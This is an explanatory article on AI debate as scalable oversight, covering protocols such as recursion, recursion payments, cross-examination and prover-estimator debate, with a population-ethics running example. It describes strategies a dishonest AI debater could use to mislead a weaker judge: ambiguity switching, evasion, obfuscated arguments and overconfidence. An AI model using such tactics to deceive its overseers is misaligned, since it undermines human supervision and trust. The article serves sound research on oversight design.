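# Debate Protocols That Keep Easily Argued Claims from Beating Complex True Ones

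## Why the easier case can win a debate

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Developers would use the verdicts mainly for training, rewarding the winner in the hope that over many debates the systems learn to give answers that survive a well-informed critic. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the wider problem of effectively supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

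In this method, as in human debate, some wrong answers are easier to argue for than the right answers they compete with. Researchers have tried to address this by changing the *debate protocol*, the rules that determine who speaks, when, and about what, and how the judge's decision is converted into a reward.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game, which runs as follows.

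1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

After training, the system can stop at step 2 and simply answer.

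In one illustration, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only this single line of argument, not a full list of considerations such as beach quality or February weather. That line counts as evidence about all the others because a debater with a stronger reply would have used it. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game, without being able to evaluate the moves.

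Irving and colleagues support this picture with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A fast procedure H stands in for the judge, who, working alone, computes H(q) for a question q. If one AI system supplies a piece of evidence x, the judge can answer any question of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds". If a second system can then raise an objection y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) holds", so the first system wins only with evidence that survives every objection. Each further round adds another layer. When the number of rounds can grow in proportion to some power of the question's length, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that H is a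 suitable judge for the problem, but real debaters and human judges meet neither condition.

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, one can hope that two debaters using their best strategies will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. In their own small test, two debating programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. The program arguing for the correct digit won 88.9% of the debates, whereas the judge identified the digit only 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. This result is encouraging, but the test was favorable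 to debate because the debaters could not lie about the pixels.

### Ease of advocacy

*Ease of advocacy* is how often a competent debater would win for a side before a given judge and within a given word limit, whether or not that side is right. Suppose two equally skilled debaters argue the same question before the same kind of judge 100 times, and the side saying "yes" wins 70 times. The ease of "yes" is then 70% and the ease of "no" is 30%.

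In these terms, the central claim of Irving and colleagues is that the correct side has an ease above 50%. This may well be true for many questions, but ease depends on the judge and the limit as well as on the facts. The same valid mathematical proof may be easy to defend before mathematicians with an afternoon to spare and nearly hopeless to defend before a lay judge who will read 300 words.

When one answer is easier to argue for than another, the difference matters more in training than in a single debate. The rules let debaters choose their answers, which Irving and colleagues count as a strength because no debater has to lie. But a system rewarded for winning will tend to move towards whichever answer wins more often, even if that answer is wrong and wins only 60 debates in 100. Eventually both debaters may open with the wrong answer, and a judge who sees two experts agree has no reason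 to suspect a mistake.

A debater can gain this advantage without making false statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater restricted to correct claims still chooses which of them to present, in what order, and how to frame them. They are concerned with what those choices can convey to a judge who reaches the right verdict, but the same freedom can presumably also help a debater win a wrong verdict.

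### Four sources of unequal ease

In what follows, the *honest debater* is the one defending the correct answer and the *dishonest debater* is the one defending a wrong answer.

The simplest reason the easier case can win is that the true one may need more words than the judge will read. Suppose the dishonest debater says that a factory closed because wages rose. The honest debater has to explain a lost contract, a loan that fell due and a change in shipping costs, none of which would have closed the factory alone. In an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) limited each debater to 100 words in each of three turns.

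Irving and colleagues have a partial answer. They say long arguments are usually long because they branch, so a debater can state a summary and let the opponent pick one part to dispute. In *recursion*, which builds on this idea, the debate continues on a single disputed sub-claim (a smaller claim supporting a larger one), then on a part of that, until the judge can decide. They note that the method works perfectly when the separate considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that it may not work in general. The factory is an awkward case because its three causes matter only together. Longer debates are the more obvious remedy, but a judge can lose track of them.

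Ambiguous claims have a different advantage. Suppose the dishonest debater says that a drug "works". If the honest debater attacks the trial data, the dishonest debater says "works" means that patients felt better. If the honest debater attacks the conclusion, the dishonest debater says it means that they lived longer. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between human players while at OpenAI, described the general pattern, commonly known as the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. The debater claims X and also claims that X implies the answer. If the opponent challenges X, the debater retreats to a weak reading that is easy to defend. If the opponent challenges the implication, the debater switches to a strong reading that makes the implication obvious.

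Barnes also saw debaters escape criticism by pretending that the opponent had meant something else, or by accusing the opponent of a mistake. A more attentive judge might not fix this, because when two physicists each say the other has made an error, a careful listener who doesn't know physics still can't tell which accusation to pursue.

The digit experiment gives some idea of how much a debater gains from being able to change its claim. In the version described above, the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which it won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it never had to commit to one. The honest program's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. To address this problem in language debates, Barnes and colleagues developed *cross-examination*, which means questioning separate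 copies of a debater that cannot see later parts of the debate.

An argument that needs every step to hold also becomes more vulnerable as it gets longer. Suppose the honest debater shows in fifty steps that a bridge will carry a certain load. The dishonest debater says that step 31 misreads a table, and the judge, who cannot read the table, begins to doubt the conclusion. Even without an opponent, a judge who gives each of fifty independent steps a 98% chance of being right should give all fifty only about a 36% chance of being right (0.98^50). The basic game makes this worse because Irving and colleagues want judges to treat a flaw in one of the opponent's points as sufficient to win. That rule keeps debates short, but it also lets a debater beat a sound argument with one plausible attack.

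Sometimes the long argument is the dishonest one. It may even be an *obfuscated argument*, which both debaters know to be flawed although neither can find the faulty step. Much of the theoretical work on debate deals with these problems. In doubly-efficient debate, one debater can object to a particular step, and the judge then checks only that step. The protocol is called *doubly-efficient* because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited computation. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a dishonest debater then gets no advantage from exponentially greater resources. Prover-estimator debate is designed for flaws that neither side can locate. A more recent protocol, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), relies on a debater who can identify the sub-claims that the outcome is most sensitive to, without needing to know whether any of them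 is false.

Finally, the judge may lean one way before the debate starts. For example, the honest debater says that a heavy ball and a light ball of the same size, dropped together from a table, land at almost the same moment. The dishonest debater says that the heavy ball lands well ahead, which the judge has always believed. *Belief bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to rate arguments by whether their conclusions already seem right. As Irving and colleagues point out, a debate that follows only one line of argument can make this worse, because the honest debater's best reply may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Judges can still change their initial view, and the human judges whom Carro and colleagues tested went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it. Organisers can measure how far a judge's leanings distort the verdicts by calibrating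 on *known-answer questions*, whose correct answers the organisers know and the judge does not.

### A moral example: the mere addition argument

The examples of the factory, the drug, the bridge and the falling balls all involve facts that someone could in principle check. Moral questions are harder. Irving and colleagues admit that a reader could accept debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where judges may have to give up a sentiment they started with.

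The running example is a moral argument from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Derek Parfit published it in 1984 and gave a shorter version in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986). Parfit used diagrams, so the numbers below are only illustrative. They measure how well a life goes, and zero marks the level at which a life stops being worth living.

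| Outcome | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 100 and 10 at 40 | 1,400 | 70 |
| B | 20 people at 75 | 1,500 | 75 |

The first premise is that adding good lives does not make an outcome worse. The ten extra people in A+ have lives well worth living, and their existence does not make the original ten worse off. Parfit imagines the two groups on opposite sides of an ocean that nobody has crossed, so the inequality between them is not the result of anyone's injustice. A+ therefore seems no worse than A.

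The second premise is that B is better than A+. If A+ changes to B, the better-off people lose 25 each, or 250 in all, while the worse-off people gain 35 each, or 350 in all. B has a higher total and average, and no inequality.

The third premise is that "better than" is transitive, so if x is better than y, and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Suppose A were better than B. Since B is better than A+, A would have to be better than A+, which the first premise denies. So B is not worse than A. Yet Parfit thinks most people believe that B *is* worse than A. He calls this clash the Mere Addition Paradox.

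The same reasoning applies to B. We can add 20 people at 30 to the 20 people at 75, then level everyone to about 56. Each round doubles the population and cuts each person's welfare by a quarter, so after sixteen rounds there are 655,360 people at a level of about 1. Enough rounds lead to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of, say, ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit calls this final population Z and describes its members' lives as painless but drab, with nothing in them except "muzak and potatoes".

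The repetition has a gap, because "not worse than" does not automatically carry over from one round to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* states the missing assumption that any two of the populations must be comparable. Given that, Z comes out better than A. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, avoids the assumption by making the original people slightly better off when the others are added. The first world has one million people at 100. The second has the same million at 101 and another 99 million at 1. The third has 100 million people at 3. Each world seems better than the one before, so two comparisons and transitivity are enough to rank the third above the first.

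This conclusion is rather easy to argue for before a judge who takes the premises one at a time. An opponent who rejects the first premise has to say that it would have been better if ten people with good lives had never existed. An opponent who rejects the second has to say that a loss of 25 to the better-off matters more than a gain of 35 to the worse-off. Parfit calls this second position the Elitist View and thinks most people would reject it.

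The opponent has replies, but they don't fit comfortably into 300 words. One is to set a critical level above zero, so that a life adds value only if it is above that level and subtracts value if it is below. With a level of 60, A scores 400, A+ scores 200 and B scores 300, so A comes out best. The opponent must then justify the level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a view also implies that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add other people whose lives are worth living. Parfit preferred to reply that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes an outcome worse even if the change greatly benefits the people affected. He concedes that this view can seem "at times, crazy".

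If a judge hears the final question first and pictures ten billion flourishing people next to a vast crowd living on muzak and potatoes, the opponent needs about one sentence. The debater defending the conclusion has to walk the judge through every step and then explain why the judge's reaction is unreliable. Huemer offers two explanations. People may be asking themselves which world they would rather live in, which ignores how many people each world contains, and people imagine all very large numbers in much the same way. Parfit (2016) replies to the second that even if we cannot properly imagine such numbers, we understand the belief that no number of barely worthwhile lives would be better. Huemer also grants that it can be rational to reject an argument without finding its flaw, as most people do with Zeno's argument that motion is impossible. So the judge's inability to name a false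 premise does not settle the debate.

The other sources of unequal ease are present too. The meaning of "barely worth living" can shift. Parfit notes that a life might be at that level because it is painless and dull, or because its ecstasies just make up for its agonies, and a debater could gain by switching between the two. Sixteen rounds also contain 32 comparisons. If a judge had an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right would be about 52%. Defenders can object that the comparisons are not independent, since the same two premises recur in every round. Parfit's reply about Mozart implies that something irreplaceable disappears at one particular step. How much doubt the repetition adds is therefore also in dispute.

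Expert judges would not remove the difficulty. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and demographers hold that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Dean Spears (2021), one of the signatories, reports that they agreed for different reasons. Some think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but would not mind if it were, and others think it makes no sense. The same two debaters could have very different chances before a panel of these signatories than before a panel of philosophers who, like Parfit, find the conclusion repugnant.

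## Narrowing a debate to one disputed step

Recursion came out of experiments in which freer forms of debate had failed. In 2019 language models could not yet argue well enough to test the method, so a team at OpenAI asked people to play the part of the AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, report on the second half of that year. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued over its answer before a judge who did not, and one of the two had to defend a wrong answer. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful use of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

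The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes. They chose such a high threshold because they were looking for a clear, systematic advantage for honesty rather than a slight statistical edge.

### Evasion and control of the narrative

In the first format, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers judged the debates. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

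One problem was that debaters could evade questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then added a new question. After a few exchanges like this, judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The debaters often ended up repeating the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words.

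The dishonest debater could also control how everyone thought about the problem by breaking the question down in a misleading way and then filling in the parts with claims that were individually true. The honest debater had to spend its turns attacking this account instead of giving its own, which the team thought made debates worse. They therefore wanted both debaters to write at the same time, each making a positive case and attacking the other's.

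### The structured rules

Under the new rules, each round starts with a claim that one debater defends and an objection that the other defends. The judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it. The round then goes as follows.

1. Both debaters write an argument made up of two to four claims. The argument, together with the claim or objection it supports, has a limit of 250 characters.
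2. Both debaters write objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. They can object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater either concedes or challenges each objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round. The team had no settled way of choosing it and, to be cautious, let the dishonest debater choose.
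5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection | The primes in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 |
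| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 | 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 | 7 |

To defend a count of nine primes up to 20, the dishonest debater can claim five up to 10 and four between 10 and 20. The second count is correct, so the honest debater disputes the first. The dishonest debater then splits the five into three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two between 5 and 10, which is false. By the last round, the judge has only a few numbers to check. The dishonest debater can still try to count 5 as "between 5 and 10". The team added cross-examination to stop this kind of shift in meaning.

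Narrowing the debate to one disputed step reduces the advantage of a short case. The 250-character limit applies to each round rather than the whole argument, so the honest debater can defend a long answer without writing it all out, as long as the answer can be split into parts.

However, the judge has to accept a good deal on trust. In the primes debate, nobody challenged the four primes between 10 and 20, so the judge never looked at them. Under the rules, judges assume that one debater is perfectly honest, so they treat anything both debaters accept as true. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the theory of debate, objects that this is a strange way for a human judge to behave, and prefers a judge who evaluates each claim on its merits. Barnes and colleagues reply that the assumption does not have to be true, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy before judges who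 assume this, debaters do best by being honest. But they worry that such judges might reward only complete honesty. A system in training would then get no credit for becoming somewhat less dishonest, and might never learn to win honestly.

### Paying to choose the step

Letting the dishonest debater pick the next step was only a temporary fix. The judge is no better placed to pick it, since a judge who could recognise the decisive objection would hardly need the debate. Choosing a debater at random to pick the step also failed, because the dishonest debater could return to the same question on each of its turns and keep the debate from ever reaching anything the judge could settle.

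In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe their 2020 solution, which they call *recursion payments*. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next step. If only one is willing, that debater gives up that part of their score and chooses. If both are willing, one of them, picked at random, chooses. If neither is willing, the debate ends.

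Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a debater loses 0.02 points for each choice. An honest debater who needs 20 choices to isolate a mistake loses 0.40 points but still gains 0.60 overall. A dishonest debater who makes as many choices attacking a sound argument loses the same amount and finds no mistake. Barnes told Filan (2021) that the penalty also stops a dishonest debater from forcing a draw by steering towards a pointless question, and that a protocol whose debates always end in draws would be unusable. The penalty must be small, because at 0.10 points per choice the honest debater would lose 2 points to win 1.

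Another change deals with arguments that mislead without containing a false claim. In the factory example, the dishonest debater might say that wages rose that year and that wages were the factory's largest expense. Both claims could be true, which leaves the honest debater no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round the question of which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can recurse on this question and argue that higher wages alone would not have closed the factory.

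They also stopped asking judges whether a claim was true. "The King of France is bald," for example, is hard to call true or false because France has no king. Asking which of two answers is better avoids this problem.

The last change concerns uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater is closer whenever the claim turns out to be true, so it wins 98 debates out of 100. A system that learns to maximise its chance of winning will learn to be overconfident.

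Barnes and Christiano replaced the win probability with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a debater the best average score for stating the probability it actually believes. A common version uses the logarithm of the probability the debater gave to the actual outcome. In the example, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points on its opponent each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 debates, its gains total about 2 points and its losses about 10.6.

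### What halving can do in theory

The primes debate is a small version of the procedure behind the PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues. For example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, might disagree about the output of a computer program that runs for a million steps. Alice states the contents of memory after 500,000 steps and after 1,000,000. If her final state is wrong, at least one half of the run must contain an error, and Bob says which. Alice then states the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Doubling the number of steps adds only one round, so 100 rounds are enough for a program that runs for 2^100 steps.

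The result covers problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, because the debaters have to be able to write down the memory's state. Debate under these rules cannot settle problems that need more, since a computer with about as much memory as the transcript takes up could work through every possible debate one at a time and find the winner. The program must also be deterministic. If each step involves some randomness, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible on its own but the final result is extremely unlikely.

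The main difficulty is that Bob has to know which half contains the error, and in general he can find out only by running the program himself. Irving and colleagues avoid this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, and they describe the result as an analogy, not a prediction about real systems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that a human could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

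Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real systems would find shortcuts for locating errors in arguments far too long to write out, but they came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters have only a feasible amount of computing power, the method can't solve problems outside the class MA. These are roughly the problems whose answers have a complete proof of manageable length that a checker using some randomness can verify. For those problems, the debaters could simply write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human could check every line.

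### Obfuscated arguments

Obfuscated arguments are a threat because real debaters have limited computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the danger as a dishonest strategy that takes little computation but forces the honest debater to solve an intractable problem to win.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but showing that they exist is easy. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that the number is not prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

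- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who can't factor the number can't reliably tell which, so it has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range again. After 20 splits there are about a million possible ranges, at most two of which contain a factor, so an honest debater who guesses each time will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim.

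Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence that none exists than failing to find a factor is. They are more worried about ordinary arguments, for which they give the following recipe.

1. Start with the answer to be defended, which may be false.
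2. Find a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should support the answer.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend each of these two claims in the same way, and repeat.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. A debater defending a false claim F can choose a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, "A implies F" is false, and if A is false, the assertion "A" is false. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and nobody knows which. Splitting each assertion in the same way for ten rounds produces 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

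The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments, and less than half of each came to about 30 claims. The debaters' probabilities for the most basic claims differed by at most about 4 percentage points (100% against 96%), and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

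The team found the problem during their own debates. In one, Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest case used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but could not find the flaw.

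It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) cites these debates as evidence that obfuscation "emerged naturally" and is not just theoretical. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. But Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment, and that an expert might find some of the arguments fishy. The expert would still have to explain that suspicion to the judge, which is hard when it comes from having solved many similar problems. The formal example shows that such arguments exist, so a protocol with a guarantee has to deal with them even if they are rare.

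Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument if it is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or if its conclusion would survive a few flaws. The second property, which is related to the stability that prover-estimator debate relies on, makes random checks more reliable. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and we check 30 of them at random. If the conclusion can be wrong only when at least 100 steps are wrong, the check will catch at least one of them about 96% of the time. If a single wrong step is enough, the check will find it only 3% of the time.

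### Recursing on the mere addition argument

The mere addition argument seems well suited to the structured rules. The debater defending it can state all three premises and the conclusion in about 150 characters, and the opponent can then choose a premise to dispute.

But critics of the argument disagree about where it goes wrong. Those who set a critical level above zero reject the first premise, that adding good lives does not make an outcome worse. Parfit's reply about Mozart counts against the second in at least one round. The philosopher Larry Temkin has questioned the third, that "better than" is transitive. A single critic may also be unsure which premise to reject but confident that B is worse than A, which is much the same position as the honest debater's in the RSA-2048 example.

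The three premises and the claim that B is worse than A cannot all be true, so their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%. A judge who considered them in four separate debates might well give each an 80% chance of being true, in which case their chances of being false would add up to only 80%. No single debate would reveal that the judge's estimates were inconsistent.

The debater defending the argument would then win if the debate narrowed to one of the premises, and the opponent would win if it narrowed to whether B is worse than A. Recursion payments would not resolve this, because neither debater expects to profit from attacking a claim that the judge finds plausible. If neither pays, the debate ends after the first round, and the judge must choose between the short argument and whatever reply the opponent fitted into 250 characters.

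It is also unclear where the recursion could stop. The primes debate ended with a few numbers that anyone could check. According to a reader's comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, recursion assumes that every correct answer rests on a tree of smaller answers, that a person can verify the ones at the bottom, and that a person can verify each of the others given the ones beneath it. For the mere addition argument, the answers at the bottom would be judgements such as whether the loss to the better-off matters more than the gain to the worse-off, and it isn't obvious that anyone can verify those.

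The essay is somewhat more hopeful. It conjectures that if an outcome violates our values, there should be some way to explain to us why it is bad, since otherwise it is unclear in what sense the values are ours. It describes this conjecture as not clearly true or false. If the conjecture is true and B is worse than A, the opponent should eventually be able to explain why, though perhaps not briefly.

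Judging the premises one at a time may also change what they seem to show. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended *holism about reasons*, the view that a consideration that favours an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. In one of his examples, I have borrowed a book from you. That is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I discover that you stole it from a library. A judge who hears only that I borrowed the book will get the case wrong.

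The inequality in A+ may be a consideration of this kind. It seems harmless when the judge compares A+ with A, because it comes only from adding people whose lives are good, but it is a reason to prefer B when the judge compares A+ with B. Temkin doubts transitivity because of cases like this, in which the factors that matter seem to depend on which two outcomes are being compared. A judge who settled the first two premises in separate debates could treat inequality differently in each without noticing.

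Defenders of recursion can reply that the debaters can carry the context into the sub-question. The opponent could ask whether A+ is worse than A if inequality counts as heavily there as it does in the comparison with B. The rules already partly allow this. Judges can read earlier rounds to understand the last one, and Barnes and Christiano have debaters give later answers on the assumption that certain earlier ones are correct. An opponent could therefore say that each premise is plausible alone, but that the third is almost certainly false if the first two are true and B is worse than A. This would at least make the judge face the conflict, though it would not show which claim to give up.

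Holism does not make everything relevant to everything else, so the opponent needs to add only the context that would change the judge's mind. But each addition uses some of the 250 characters, and the debaters may disagree about what belongs in the question. For example, the defender could say that inequality should count for less when it harms nobody, and the judge would then have to decide that moral question before returning to the premise.

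## Questioning separate copies of a debater

Recursion works only if claims keep the same meaning as the debate narrows. Under the structured rules, each round isolates one claim from the surrounding argument and limits the debaters to 250 characters, so words that were clear in context can easily become ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues repeatedly ran into this problem in their physics debates. They could not solve it by telling judges to rule against ambiguous claims, because an honest debater will also make some within that limit.

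### The iceberg's displacement

One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so it displaces more water and the tub overflows.

A floating object displaces its own weight in water. The escaping air weighs almost nothing, so the total displacement stays about the same. But more of the ice is now below the waterline, where it takes up space the air used to fill. "The iceberg's displacement" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean the displacement of the ice alone, which increases, or that of the ice and air together, which does not. The water would spill over only if the combined displacement increased.

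The dishonest debater can use whichever meaning is convenient. They can claim to have meant the ice alone when the honest debater says that the displacement doesn't increase, and the ice and the air when the honest debater says that the water won't spill over. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the switch to the judge didn't work reliably, and they expected much more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume.

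### Asking a copy what it meant

The rules for cross-examination are as follows.

1. A debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier, which can be a claim, an objection or a previous answer.
2. The debater writes a question about it, of at most 200 characters.
3. A copy of the opponent, taken just after it wrote the original text, answers in at most 200 characters. The copy has seen nothing that happened later.
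4. The debater can repeat the question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
5. The chosen question and answer go into the transcript in place of an argument.

Questioning a separate copy of a debater is easy when the debater is a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which proves theorems about debaters with limited computing power, points out that removing the earlier debate messages from the model's context is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar version, in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate at any point and ask it whether a statement is true or false. The answer then goes back into the main debate.

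Suppose the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice.

| What the copies usually reply | What the honest debater does |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Quotes the answer and disputes the claim that the water spills over, since more ice below the waterline doesn't mean a larger total displacement |
| The ice and the air | Quotes the answer and disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks and displaces more, since the air doesn't sink but escapes |
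| Neither, or no answer | Rephrases the question to meet the objection, then quotes a reply to show that the opponent is being evasive |

In the main debate, the dishonest debater hears the challenge before choosing a meaning, but a copy has to choose first because the honest debater decides what to challenge only after hearing its answer. Answering at random doesn't help the dishonest debater. If each copy is equally likely to give either meaning, asking ten copies will produce both meanings about 99.8% of the time, and the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

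Cross-examination also settles the debate about prime numbers. The honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in mathematical symbols, and the copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, a range that contains only one prime, 7. If the copy had included 5, the dishonest debater would have counted 5 twice, and the honest debater could have disputed the total instead.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time. Debaters can also use it early to build a list of claims that both sides accept. Barnes and colleagues thought the method looked promising in several practical examples, but that is much weaker evidence than a measured win rate.

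Letting the dishonest debater choose which answer to show the judge could also hurt the honest debater. If an honest copy words its answer badly 10% of the time, a dishonest debater who asks ten times will get at least one bad answer about 65% of the time, and can show the judge that one alone. Showing the judge a count of all ten answers would reduce this risk with little extra work.

### Substitutes for human debaters

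Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for their experiments.

One is *backtracking*, in which the debate returns to an earlier round if Bob answers a question about that round in a way Alice didn't expect. Bob confirms his answer, and they replay the debate from there, with Alice free to make different moves. If a debate reaches the end without backtracking, each debater must have been able to predict the answers that mattered, which has much the same effect as committing to them in advance. The method depends on good faith, since a debater who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back.

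The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and both write notes that the judge doesn't see. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning when it was convenient, she can issue a challenge. Bob's partner reads the debate and the notes up to the disputed claim, then answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner reads everything, including both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate. If Bob has kept to one meaning, the two answers should be hard to tell apart.

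Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version when they published it, and readers soon pointed out a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any debater whose chance of winning has fallen below 50% should issue a challenge, even against an honest opponent. One reader suggested using yes-or-no questions and making Bob's team lose if the two answers differ, but noted that Alice could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people would probably disagree about it.

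### From PSPACE to NEXP

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP includes all of PSPACE and consists roughly of problems whose "yes" answers all have proofs that a computer can check, though the proofs may be exponentially long.

A map-colouring puzzle shows where the extra power comes from. Imagine a map with 2^100 countries and a short rule that determines which of them share a border. One debater claims that three colours are enough to colour the map so that no two neighbours match. The colouring is far too long to write down, so the judge can ask about only a few countries. A debater who remembers the conversation can make up each colour to fit the answers it has already given.

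Separate copies can't do this, because each copy hears about one country and has to name a colour without knowing which other countries have come up. If the copies always give the same answer about the same country, they have in effect committed to a complete colouring. If no valid colouring exists, two neighbouring countries must have the same colour. The opponent works out which two and quotes the answers, so the judge has to read only two colours. If copies give different answers about the same country, the opponent can quote that contradiction instead.

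Cross-examination fixes the halving procedure in the same way. Halving fails when a program's memory is too large to describe fully to the judge, because the debaters can only describe its contents vaguely. After two rounds, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague. The dishonest debater can then find a reading of the middle that fits the start and another that fits the end, even if no reading fits both. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies from the beginning of the debate about individual bits of memory. The answers settle the contents at every step, so the debate can narrow to a single wrong step that involves only a few bits.

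The argument depends on the honest debater knowing how the opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the two debaters copies of each other, so that each knows everything the other knows. This is doubtful when computing power is limited, because each debater may put most of its effort into its own case. Cross-examination also doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a dishonest debater can commit to every detail of such an argument and the honest debater still won't know which detail is wrong.

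### Evasive answers and oversized concepts

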